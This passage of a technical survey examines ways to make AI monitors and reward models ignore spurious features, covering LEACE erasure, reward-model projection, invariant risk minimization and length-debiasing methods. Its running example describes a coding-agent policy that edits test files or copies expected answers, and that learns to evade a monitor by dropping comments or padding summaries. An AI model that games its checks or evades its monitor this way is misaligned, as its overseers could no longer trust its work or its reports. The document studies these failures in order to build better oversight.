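The guarantee also covers only the data used to calculate the edit. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear classifier trained and tested on those data will perform at chance by construction, so its failure does not show whether the erasure works on new data.

### Erasing a feature that predicts the label

Making the averages equal over all transcripts is a linear version of marginal independence, so it causes similar problems when the feature is correlated with the label. He and colleagues prove that, in that case, any edit that equalises the averages both overall and within each true class must also remove all linear information about the label.

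In the running example of 1,000 transcripts, 10% of those with a comment are bad and 90% of those without. Suppose LEACE has erased comments from a monitor's representation, and the monitor's last layer is linear. If bad transcripts score on average one point higher than good ones, with or without comments, the average scores have to follow this pattern (up to a constant):

| | Comment | No comment |
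|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bad | 1.8 | 1 |

Both columns have the same average, 0.9, when weighted by the number of good and bad transcripts, as LEACE requires. But comments now make a transcript look more suspicious. A good transcript with a comment looks almost as suspicious as a bad one without one, and a policy could lower its score by leaving comments out.

He and colleagues propose equalising the averages within each true class instead. If the feature and the class label each have two values, this removes at most two directions. The developer needs examples labelled with both the feature and the true class to calculate the edit, but not afterwards. After the edit, the monitor can still score every good transcript 0 and every bad one 1. Ravfogel and colleagues had made a similar adjustment by training each round's classifier on examples from a single, randomly chosen class.

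One of He and colleagues' tests closely resembles the comment problem. It used chest X-rays, where the label was whether the image showed a collapsed lung and the feature was whether it showed a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat the condition. A collapsed lung appeared in 88% of images with a tube and 11% of images without one. Other researchers had already found diagnostic classifiers that used the tube as a shortcut. After ordinary LEACE, an attacker could still detect tubes among images with the same diagnosis. The within-class version leaked about as little of this information as LEACE did, and it recovered most of the diagnostic accuracy that a linear classifier had lost under LEACE.

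### Projection in five reward models

Fein and colleagues applied a simpler projection to finished reward models. Three came from the Skywork family, including the leader on the benchmark RewardBench2, and a fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. The method needs two matched sets of answers that differ in the unwanted feature. From the reward model's final-layer activations $h^+$ and $h^-$ on the two sets, it calculates

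$$p = \frac{\bar h^+ - \bar h^-}{\lVert \bar h^+ - \bar h^-\rVert}, \qquad h_{\text{null}} = h - \alpha\,(p^\top h)\,p.$$

The bars denote averages, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the correction. Fein and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1 in all but one experiment. At $\alpha = 1$ the two averages become equal along every direction, so the result satisfies the linear guarantee on the matched answers. LEACE would satisfy it with a smaller edit. To remove several features, they first make the directions perpendicular to one another.

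If the reward is a linear function $v^\top h + b$ of the activations $h$, the correction subtracts $\alpha\,(v^\top p)(p^\top h)$ from the reward. The sign of $v^\top p$ shows whether the model rewards or penalises the feature, so the same formula can correct a bias in either direction.

The length test used school maths problems from GSM8K. A language model wrote a concise correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect answer (184 words) to each problem, then expanded the correct one to 477 words. Because the expanded answer reaches the same solution, a reward model should score it above the incorrect answer as often as it does the concise one. The table shows how often each model scored the correct answer above the incorrect one, before and after the correction.

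| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% → 45.8% | 83.7% → 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% → 78.9% | 67.5% → 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% → 84.5% | 71.0% → 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% → 81.9% | 56.2% → 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% → 75.3% | 67.7% → 69.8% |

DeBERTa has the traditional bias toward long answers. It can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones of similar length, so its 83.7% comes almost entirely from this bias, which the correction rightly removes. The developers of the four newer models selected training data to avoid rewarding length, and the models now penalise it. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, expanding a correct answer cut its chance of beating an incorrect one by 25 percentage points. A policy trained against a model with this *overcorrection* could gain by leaving out useful steps. Part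 of the penalty may be deserved if the expansion introduced errors or clumsy writing, but the projection removed most of it in three of the four models without hurting accuracy on concise answers.

A simple correlation between reward and length would not have revealed this. On RewardBench2, all four newer models gave longer answers *higher* rewards on average, with rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.47. But those answers differ in question and quality, whereas the maths test holds the question and the solution fixed.

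The uncertainty experiment compared plain answers with the same answers preceded by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Hedging a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points. After the correction, hedging changed accuracy by between -1.8 and +3.6 points. Overall, each corrected model preferred the plain version of a correct answer on questions it had ranked correctly, and the hedged version on questions it had ranked incorrectly.

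However, the right strength differed between models. Fein and colleagues also attached statements of low, medium or high confidence to answers, and measured how well the model's preferred confidence level correlated with its correctness. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, full strength raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39, but $\alpha=1.5$ reduced it to almost zero. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which started at 0.35, even full strength reduced it to 0.13.

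The correction was less consistent at reducing position bias, a tendency to favour an answer because of its place in a list. On multiple-choice maths questions, the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across positions of the correct answer fell from 27.7 points to 4.3 after the correction. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the standard deviation stayed at about 7.6 points.

The length correction reduced general quality slightly, lowering average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. AllenAI-Llama-8B lost 1.9 points. Fein and colleagues set their statistical test to allow a loss of up to 5 points, though, which is about the gap between the first and fifth models on the leaderboard.

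They also used the corrected models for best-of-64 sampling on new maths problems. The average correlation between reward and length among answers to the same question fell from 0.076 to 0.007 in absolute value. The selected answers were correct 62.8% of the time, up from 62.1%, and nearly all the gain came from DeBERTa.

### Two biases that did not yield

Sycophancy was harder to correct. Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models answered correctly and added a user's incorrect suggestion. The models then preferred the suggested answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing the direction for agreement with the user often reduced this error, but it also reduced agreement with users who were right. On one set of questions, Skywork-Qwen-8B preferred incorrect suggestions 36.5% of the time before the correction and 16.0% after. On questions it had got wrong without a suggestion, its rate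 of preferring correct suggestions fell from 57.0% to 16.8%.

This seems to be because the models represent good and bad agreement in much the same way. Linear classifiers trained to distinguish the two from the models' activations had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.77, while the equivalent classifiers for length had 0.84 to 1.00. A projection can remove agreement, but removing only unwarranted agreement would require a direction that encodes whether the user is right.

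The other resistant bias was sensitivity to model style. Fein and colleagues measured how typical each answer was of each of ten language models, relative to the other nine. Every reward model's scores correlated with some of these measures, at about 0.1 on average and up to 0.37.

The evidence that projection can't fix this bias is weaker. It comes mainly from a test of how well linear classifiers could detect style, which gave AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.85. Removing one direction lowered these to between 0.53 and 0.62. Length was still detectable after the same step, with AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.77, so the test doesn't clearly distinguish style from the biases that projection did reduce. A more practical obstacle is that style is mixed up with content, and its effect on the reward may vary with the prompt.

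### When a remaining trace matters

Elazar and Goldberg wanted to keep sensitive information out of a representation. An overseer, as in the pivot method, needs only a score that is independent of the feature a policy can manipulate, so their result is less damaging for oversight than it first appears. A monitor that checks whether comments describe the code truthfully even has to represent the comments internally.

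This reply works if people use only the score and the developer freezes the whole classifier before testing that score with a new attacker.

The reply fails if the edit happens partway through a network, because the later layers are non-linear and can recover what a linear classifier would miss. Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier can recover the feature even from the output probabilities of a classifier trained on erased data. To address this, they propose *concept scrubbing*, which applies LEACE to every layer in order, since each edit changes the input to the next layer.

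Scrubbing a feature can substantially reduce a model's performance when the model relies on that feature. Removing part-of-speech information from every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing the same number of random directions had no measurable effect. A monitor presumably has to tell comments from code to understand a program, so scrubbing that distinction might also reduce its performance.

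Further training can also make a remaining trace harmful. Belrose and colleagues used BERT to predict people's professions from short biographies. Before erasure, the rate at which the classifier correctly identified people's professions differed between women and men by 0.198 (root mean square over professions). Erasing gender reduced this gap to 0.084. When they then refitted the last layer on the erased representations, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose again to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem, because erasure equalises the averages for women and men across all professions together, but gender differences can remain within a single profession.

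Regularly retraining a monitor's last layer on new transcripts could have the same result. If comments still predict good behaviour in those transcripts, using any remaining trace of them lowers the training loss. Penalising the score's dependence on comments during each refit would counter this. If the retraining also changes the encoder, the old projection may no longer match the directions that encode comments. Belrose and colleagues suggest building scrubbing into training itself, but leave open whether training would then make the scrubbing ineffective by encoding the feature non-linearly.

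## Learning invariance from several environments, and failing on a new one

All the methods described so far require the developer to name the feature in advance. A developer who suspects that a monitor relies on comments can penalise that reliance, but the monitor may also rely on a pattern that nobody has noticed. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method that needs only a record of where each example came from.

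*Invariant Risk Minimization* gives the example of a classifier that learns to recognise cows by the grass they stand on. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs are on grass, and 90% in another's. The link between cows and grass varies, which suggests it's a quirk of the data, whereas the shape of a cow is the same in both countries. Each dataset collected under its own conditions is called an *environment*. Developers usually shuffle their data together before training, which removes the record of which environment each example came from.

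The same idea could apply to the 1,000 coding transcripts. Suppose a developer adds 1,000 more from a second agent. Half are bad again, but this agent writes comments in 70% of its good transcripts and 30% of its bad ones. A transcript without a comment is bad 90% of the time in the first set and 70% of the time in the second, so no single weight for comments is best in both. Suppose also that a check for edited test files catches 80% of bad transcripts and flags 10% of good ones in both sets, so 89% of the transcripts it flags in each set are bad. A method that keeps only stable evidence would keep the check and drop the comments, even though the developer never told it to ignore comments.

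### The objective and its practical version

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits a classifier into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into a list of numbers, and a final layer $w$, which turns those numbers into a prediction. With $R^e$ as the average loss in training environment $e$, the objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \sum_{e} R^e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{with} \quad R^e(w\circ\Phi) \le R^e(v\circ\Phi) \;\text{ for every environment } e \text{ and every final layer } v.$$

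The constraint means that retraining the final layer on any one environment would not improve its performance there. For the usual losses, this holds when each value of the representation has the same average label in every environment. For a monitor, each score would have to correspond to the same probability of misbehaviour in every environment. This is closer to requiring that flags be equally reliable across groups than to requiring equal error rates, as conditional independence does.

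The constraint is hard to enforce, because each candidate $\Phi$ calls for a separate training run in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore use a practical version, IRMv1, in which $\Phi$ outputs the score itself and $w$ is fixed at the number 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \sum_{e} \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, R^e(w\cdot\Phi) \right\rVert^2 \right].$$

The gradient measures whether multiplying every score by a number slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss in that environment. A monitor that gives comments a compromise weight is underconfident in environments where comments are a reliable sign and overconfident in those where they aren't, so the penalty applies in both.

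### Coloured digits

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on images of handwritten digits. The classifier had to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9, but they flipped 25% of the labels at random, so a classifier that read every digit perfectly would still be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green according to its label, with the wrong colour for 20% of images in one training environment and 10% in the other. On average, colour predicted the label 85% of the time in training, so it was a better guide than the digit. In the test environment, 90% of images had the wrong colour.

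| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

IRMv1 came within about six points of the greyscale model on the test images, without any information that colour was the problem.

The practical penalty can fail on a problem almost identical to this one. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) reduced each image to two values, $x_1$ for the digit and $x_2$ for the colour, each +1 or −1 like the label $y$. The digit disagrees with the label 10% of the time, while the colour disagrees 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other, so the digit is the better guide.

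Consider a score $f = a x_1 + b x_2$. With squared loss, the penalty is zero when $\mathbb{E}[fy] = \mathbb{E}[f^2]$. If $c$ is the correlation between colour and label, these two quantities are

$$\mathbb{E}[fy] = 0.8a + bc, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f^2] = a^2 + b^2 + 1.6\,abc.$$

At $a = 0.625$ the two terms containing $c$ are equal, and $b \approx 0.331$ makes the remaining terms equal too. The penalty is then zero for every value of $c$, so it would not detect the score's use of colour even with an unlimited number of environments. Kamath and colleagues report this solution. When colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time, the solution's loss is 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.18 for the digit-only rule that the full IRM objective selects. All three rules make the same yes-or-no predictions and differ only in confidence. That difference matters here because a policy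 in training receives the score itself as its reward, and a monitor with a strict threshold also depends on the score's confidence.

### How many environments it takes

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed the full objective with unlimited data. In their model, some features have a fixed relationship with the label, and $d_e$ others have one that changes with the environment. If the classifier receives a linear mixture of these features and $\Phi$ is linear, IRM recovers the best invariant classifier when the number of environments $E$ exceeds $d_e$. With $d_e$ environments or fewer, the solution with the lowest loss relies on the features whose relationship with the label changes.

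This happens because changes in different features can cancel out. Suppose that in one environment good transcripts score 2 units higher than bad ones on a measure of commenting and 1 unit higher on a measure of summarising, while in a second environment the differences are 1 and 2. The difference on each measure changes between environments, but good transcripts score 3 units higher on the sum in both. If the noise is also the same, the sum appears invariant. A third environment in which both differences are 1 unit would show that it isn't, because the difference in the sum would fall to 2.

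A language model's internal representation has thousands of dimensions, so a developer is unlikely to have more environments than changeable features. The condition may be stricter than necessary in practice. Arjovsky and colleagues proved a similar result for the linear case, but two environments were enough in their digit experiment.

In the non-linear case, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a classifier that uses only invariant features on inputs close to the training environments and all features on other inputs. Its penalty shrinks exponentially as $d_e$ grows, and a developer would need exponentially many examples to tell it from a truly invariant classifier. In an environment far enough from the training ones, its predictions match those of an ordinarily trained classifier on nearly every input, and if the correlations reverse there, its accuracy can fall close to zero. The proof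 shows that such a classifier exists and does well on the objective, but not whether gradient descent would find it.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

Two of IRM's inventors, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, later ran an influential test of such methods in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets, each time keeping one environment for testing. When they chose settings using held-back data from the training environments, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy, IRM 66.0% and gradient reversal 66.4%. The best method, which matches the means and covariances of features across environments, reached 67.2%. They suspect that ordinary training did so well because they used a larger network, varied the training images more and tuned carefully.

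The choice of settings mattered most on the coloured digits. Averaged over the three environments, each used in turn as the test set, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose the settings using data from the test environment, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. So IRM beat ordinary training only when they tuned it on the environment that was supposed to be new, which a developer can't do for a policy that doesn't exist yet.

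The other six datasets are a weaker test of what IRM was designed to do, because they contain no deliberately added shortcut whose correlation with the label reverses between environments. Their environments differ in how the pictures look, for instance photographs and cartoons, but probably not in which label fits a picture.

More recent work fits this distinction. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) credits Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's result with moving the field towards stricter evaluation. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) found that no training objective significantly beat ordinary training in either of its two settings, and that several did significantly worse in one.

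IRM does much better when researchers build the environments around a shortcut. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) created shortcuts in three text datasets, using three methods for each. For some, they inserted words that matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other. They reversed all the shortcuts in the test data. On the reversed data, IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it lost 2.2 to 11.7 points on data like the training data. Its advantage generally grew as the environments differed more, and when the environments are identical, IRM reduces to ordinary training.

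Grunenwald and colleagues also used a naturally occurring correlation, between gender and profession in short biographies. They selected biographies so that gender matched the stereotype 99% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the link for the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43.4% to 78.8%. The benefit was less clear when they inserted actors' names into film reviews. A moderate penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as strong made the classifier far less sensitive to misleading names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

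All these experiments trained only a linear layer on top of a small, frozen language model. This rules out the non-linear failure that Rosenfeld and colleagues describe, so the results may not carry over to a monitor whose whole network is trainable.

Lopez-Paz (2026), in *Against All Likelihood*, still argues for invariance as a principle but concedes that the evidence for IRM over ordinary training "was limited". The paper attributes this partly to labels supplying only a few bits of information, which leaves many possible rules open, and partly to the optimisation being hard. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, construct cases where the data are sufficient to identify the invariant feature but, assuming that a certain search problem is hard, no efficient algorithm can find it.

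### Two simulators and a third

Physicists have tried making a classifier ignore the difference between two environments and then testing it on a third. In *A Cautionary Tale of Decorrelating Theory Uncertainties*, Ghosh and Nachman used simulation programs as the environments. Nobody can calculate from first principles how quarks and gluons turn into the particles that reach a detector, so each program uses an approximate model of this step. Two of the programs, Pythia and Herwig, use different models, and physicists often take the difference between their predictions as the uncertainty.

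The task was again to pick out jets from W bosons, this time with seven inputs. Ghosh and Nachman trained an ordinary classifier on Pythia jets. They trained a second classifier on jets from both Pythia and Herwig, using gradient reversal and an adversary that used the classifier's score and the jet's true class to guess which program had produced the jet. At a threshold that kept 10% of the W jets, the ordinary classifier's background rejection differed by about 40% between Pythia and Herwig. Adversarial training cut the difference to about 20%, with some loss of rejection. On jets from a third program, Sherpa, which neither classifier had seen in training, the difference in rejection from Pythia was nearly the same for both classifiers.

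A physicist with only Pythia and Herwig would conclude that adversarial training had halved the uncertainty, when the error on Sherpa had hardly changed.

Ghosh and Nachman's second experiment involved an uncertainty that varies continuously. The classifier separated collisions that produce a single top quark from those that produce a W boson and jets. Theorists calculate such processes as a series of corrections and stop after a few terms. The truncated result depends on an arbitrary setting called the factorization scale, so physicists halve and double the scale and take the change in the result as the uncertainty from the missing terms. Ghosh and Nachman stopped at the lowest level of precision (leading order) so that they could use the next level as a reference. Their adversary tried to recover the scale from the classifier's score.

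At 10% signal efficiency, the ordinary classifier's background rejection was about 75. It was about 15% lower when the top-quark simulation included the next-order corrections. Adversarial training roughly halved the rejection and reduced its sensitivity to the scale by a factor of two or more, but the gap between the leading-order and next-order results stayed about the same or grew.

In both experiments, training removed the difference that physicists normally use to estimate the error. Ghosh and Nachman say this leaves no way to gauge the uncertainty. Adding Sherpa to the training data would not solve the problem, because some variation will remain outside the training set until physicists know every source of the error. Ghosh and Nachman advise against decorrelating uncertainties of this kind, but their warning doesn't apply when the nuisance is a fully understood component with a clear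 statistical meaning.

For a monitor, the presence of a comment is closer to the safe case, because a developer can cover both possibilities by adding or deleting comments. Differences between policies are more like differences between simulators. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of one policy's misbehaviour and 60% of another's. The gap is a rough warning that the catch rate may change again with the next policy. If the developer trains the monitor to treat the two policies alike, it might catch 70% from each, and the developer would lose that warning. The monitor might still catch only 50% of a third policy's misbehaviour, the same as before this training.

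A developer can get some warning that a monitor will fail on a new policy by leaving at least one policy out of training and using it only for testing. This works only if the developer tests sparingly, because adjusting the monitor in response to the results fits it to that policy too. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz limited each method to 20 evaluations on the test environment for a similar reason.

### Environments for an oversight classifier

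Environments for a monitor or reward model could be transcripts from different policies, from different stages of one policy's training, or from one policy given different prompts. Lopez-Paz proposes using different prompts and models as environments for language models in general, but warns that one model's answers in different contexts are not independent. Such answers can reveal effects of wording, but not errors that run through the model's whole training corpus. Lopez-Paz also considers it a central obstacle that no general method exists for choosing environments.

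The environments have to differ enough in how strong the unwanted correlation is. In a simplified linear model, Zhou and colleagues find that halving the difference between environments quadruples the number of examples needed in each, while doubling the number of environments only halves that number. Neighbouring checkpoints from one training run probably write comments at nearly the same rate, so twenty of them could be less useful than two unrelated policies.

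The useful evidence must also indicate misbehaviour equally reliably in every environment, and it won't if some policies misbehave more often than others. When half of the transcripts are bad, 89% of the flags from the check for edited test files are correct, but when only 10% are bad, 47% are correct, so IRM would treat the check as unstable evidence. A developer who stages the misbehaviour can keep the proportions equal, as Grunenwald and colleagues did with their classes. With labels from ordinary use, the developer would have to reweight the transcripts.

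IRM also does not remove biases that every environment shares. If annotators favour long answers equally strongly in every preference dataset, length predicts their choices equally well everywhere, so IRM's penalty does not discourage the model from using it. The developer would still have to identify length as a bias and remove it with a decorrelation penalty.

*The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models that score answers about images learned shortcuts from the text alone, which worked on data like the training data but generalised poorly. A training method designed to counter these shortcuts raised average accuracy on six kinds of new data from 68.1% to 78.5%.

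When conditions change gradually, a developer may not be able to divide the data into environments. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) uses only the order in which the data arrived. A detector computes a score that grows when the sequence is changing over time. Training penalises this score, so the representation has to hide the change while remaining useful for the task. Transcripts saved during a policy's training already come in order. But the method assumes that the data already contain a mild form of the shift that later becomes stronger or reverses, and a policy may change in a way that its earlier transcripts do not show at all.

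A policy that is still learning creates a new environment, which depends partly on the classifier. The monitor that relies on the sum of commenting and summarising does so because the sum was stable in both training environments. A policy trained against it would shift towards bad transcripts with many comments and a long summary, and the sum would stop separating good from bad. The developer can collect these transcripts as a third environment and retrain. But in the linear analysis of Rosenfeld and colleagues, each new environment removes only one direction. With 1,000 changeable features and 20 environments, a solution can still use 981 directions. Although the policy won't be able to manipulate all of them, it needs only one that works.

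Good average performance gives little protection against this kind of shift. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) compares a rule that is wrong 30% of the time in every environment with a rule that is never wrong in half of them and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training on the pooled data selects the second rule, because its average error is only 25%. A policy trained against that rule would tend to move towards the environments where the rule is wrong half the time.

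Arjovsky and colleagues aim for low error in the worst environment, but they consider only environments in which the label depends on its causes in the same way as in training. A policy can break that assumption by finding a new way to misbehave. If it stops editing test files and instead copies the expected answers into its code, a check for edited test files misses it, even if the check was equally reliable in every environment the developer collected.

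## Reward models trained to ignore length and style

A developer who collects several environments doesn't have to name the feature the model should ignore. Most researchers who correct reward models instead start with a feature they already know is a problem, usually length, because a program can measure it exactly. Their methods need different amounts of information about the feature. Some need the length of every answer, one needs only an indication of which of two answers is longer, and two need no list of unwanted features.

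### A separate output for length

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave a reward model two final layers instead of one. Both use the same internal representation of the prompt and answer. One produces a quality score $r^Q$ and the other a length score $r^L$, and the usual Bradley–Terry loss applies to their sum. An extra term separates their roles:

$$|\rho(r^Q, L)| - \rho(r^L, L).$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the answer, and $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a batch. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when the length score rises linearly with length and the quality score has no linear relationship with length. A further penalty pushes the two layers' weights towards being perpendicular. After training, the developer discards the length layer and trains the policy on $r^Q$ alone.

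The length layer gives the model a separate score for fitting choices that people made because of length. If annotators chose the longer of two equally good answers, a model with a single score could fit that choice only by rewarding length. With two scores, the length score can account for the choice, so the quality score doesn't have to reward length.

Chen and colleagues trained their reward model on about 22,000 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. They split each batch of 128 across several processors, so they gathered all the scores and lengths before calculating the correlation between them. On the test set, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

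But the corrected model still favoured longer answers. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer, but only 45.4% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one, up from 39.3% before the correction. People chose the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs, so the corrected model must have picked it in about 73% of them, compared with 78% for the ordinary model. A model that agreed with people 69% of the time in both groups would have picked the longer answer in 56% of the pairs.

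Part of the explanation may be that the correlation mixes answers to different questions. Suppose one question has answers of 100 and 200 words that score 1.0 and 2.0, and another has answers of 300 and 400 words that score 0.5 and 1.5. The correlation between score and length is zero, but the longer answer to each question scores higher. A policy answers one question at a time, so it would gain by writing more. ODIN's penalty has the same problem, because it uses one correlation over the chosen answers in a batch and another over the rejected ones, and so rarely compares two answers to the same question. Some of the remaining preference for length may also be justified, if the longer answers were better.

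Chen and colleagues also trained policies with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and ReMax. GPT-4 and a small panel of students both rated the policies trained with ODIN above other policies whose responses were of similar length.

### Learning the shape of the bias

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, also use the length of every answer, but they don't assume that its effect on the reward is linear. They first train an ordinary reward model and let it become biased. They then train a small second network to predict the reward from length alone, by maximizing the correlation between its output, a curve $g(L)$, and the reward $r$. After that, they alternate between the two networks, training each for eight steps at a time. The reward model learns to rank answers while reducing the correlation between its rewards and the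 current curve, and the small network then updates the curve.

This works like adversarial training with the prediction reversed, since the second network predicts the score from the feature. If it finds the best possible curve, the correlation is

$$\max_g \rho\big(r, g(L)\big) = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[r\mid L]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(r)}},$$

which is zero only when the average reward is the same at every length. In the earlier example where length determined the reward but the Pearson correlation was zero, the curve $g$ would match the reward perfectly, so this penalty would be at its maximum.

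Zhao and colleagues found that the reward rose steadily up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, and in some cases fell slightly for longer answers. The common fix of subtracting a fixed amount per token can therefore penalize long answers too much. If the bias adds 0.01 per token up to 100 tokens and nothing after that, a 1,000-token answer gets a bonus of 1. A penalty of 0.01 per token would subtract 10, leaving the answer's reward 9 points too low.

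Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on a dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness preferences, in which people chose the longer answer 58% of the time. The table gives results for reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B. The last column is calculated from the other two and the 58% share.

| Reward model | Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | Share of pairs in which the model prefers the longer answer |
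|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 65% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 63% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 63% |
| Bias fitting | 73.6% | 65.7% | 57% |

Overall accuracy was about 70% for all four. A model that was right 70% of the time in both groups would prefer the longer answer in 53% of pairs, so bias fitting removed most of the excess preference for longer answers and ODIN removed a small part of it. On Gemma2-9B, bias fitting's accuracies in the two groups were even closer, at 69.1% and 66.4%.

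Zhao and colleagues tested their reward model with best-of-8 sampling and with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without scoring new answers during training. With best-of-8 sampling on Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 preferred the answers their reward model selected to the starting model's in 72.6% of comparisons, adjusted for length. The figure was 71.4% for ODIN and 68.3% for the ordinary reward model. Zhao and colleagues did not run PPO because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to settings. They also question whether the correlation between reward and length should be zero, since people often want detail and sometimes ask for it.

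### Comparing whole distributions

Bias fitting only makes average rewards equal across lengths, so, like linear erasure, it can leave other differences in place. Suppose short answers always score 0 and long ones score −1 or 1, equally often. Best-of-8 sampling from four short and four long answers would then select a long one whenever at least one of the long answers scores 1, which happens 94% of the time.

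The maximum mean discrepancy, which Wang and colleagues use as their penalty, does detect this difference. With a function $k(a,b)$ that measures how similar two scores are, its square is

$$\mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are scores of short answers and $y$ and $y'$ are scores of long ones. A common choice is $k(a,b) = e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. In the example, the three averages are 1, 0.57 and 0.61, so the squared discrepancy is about 0.35.

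Length takes many values, so Wang and colleagues divide it into bins and add up the discrepancies between every pair of bins. The penalty can't detect dependence on length within a bin. If one bin covers 200 to 400 words, a policy may still raise its reward by changing the length of its answers within that range. Narrower bins reduce this problem, but each contains fewer answers, and ten bins already require 45 comparisons. The comparison also mixes answers to different questions, as ODIN's does.

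Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) object in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* that forcing distributions to match can erase real differences between groups of answers. Wang and colleagues' conditional variant, which compares chosen answers only with other chosen answers and rejected answers only with other rejected answers, should reduce this problem.

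### Using only which answer is longer

Li and colleagues' own method, DIR, needs less information about length. They label each training pair $b=1$ if the chosen answer is longer and $b=0$ if it isn't. A small classifier $q$ predicts this label from $\Delta h$, the difference between the reward model's internal representations of the chosen and rejected answers. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the penalty is

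$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i\mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log q(b_j\mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

The first term measures how well $q$ predicts each pair's own label, and the second measures how well the same predictions fit labels from the whole batch. If half the pairs have each label, the penalty is 0.69 when $q$ always gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and zero when it always gives each label a probability of 0.5.

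When $q$ is accurate, this quantity is an upper bound on the *mutual information* between $\Delta h$ and $b$, which is zero only if the two are independent. The reward model's loss is the ranking loss plus $\lambda$ times the penalty. Training alternates between improving $q$ and updating the reward model, so $q$ is another adversary, and the bound is less reliable when $q$ is less accurate.

DIR compares two answers to the same question, which avoids the blind spot in the pooled correlation. If the final layer is linear, the difference between the two rewards depends only on $\Delta h$. If DIR fully succeeded, the reward model would therefore be equally accurate whether people had chosen the longer or the shorter answer. However, the label ignores how much longer one answer is, so a gap of one word counts as much as a gap of 1,000.

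On the benchmark RM-Bench, the correlation between reward and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. This correlation is computed across different questions, so it isn't a good measure of what DIR is designed to remove. Accuracy at each of the benchmark's difficulty levels is more informative. A pair is hard if the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, and easy if the right one does. With $\lambda=1$, accuracy was 47.9% on hard pairs and 88.9% on easy ones, so most of the style bias probably remained. With $\lambda=10$, the figures were 64.4% and 74.9%.

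Li and colleagues interpret the gain on hard pairs as better judgement of challenging prompts. The loss on easy pairs suggests a simpler explanation, that the model stopped favouring elaborate answers. Accuracy on a second benchmark, RewardBench, dropped at $\lambda=10$, which they call overcorrection. They used $\lambda=1$ in their main experiments.

They also tested flattering but wrong answers. In the most heavily altered training set, they added "Yes, you are right." to one answer in 80% of the pairs, attaching it to the chosen answer 70% of the time and to the rejected one otherwise. At test time, they attached it only to rejected answers.

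| Reward model | Accuracy without the phrase | Accuracy with the phrase on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| InfoRM | 86.4% | 84.0% |
| DIR | 87.2% | 86.2% |

InfoRM, an earlier method that compresses the reward model's representation without targeting any particular feature, removed most of the ordinary model's loss, so targeting the phrase added only a little. Differences of a few points may also be noise. DIR's two accuracies differed by four points even in another training set where the phrase carried no information because it was equally common in chosen and rejected answers.

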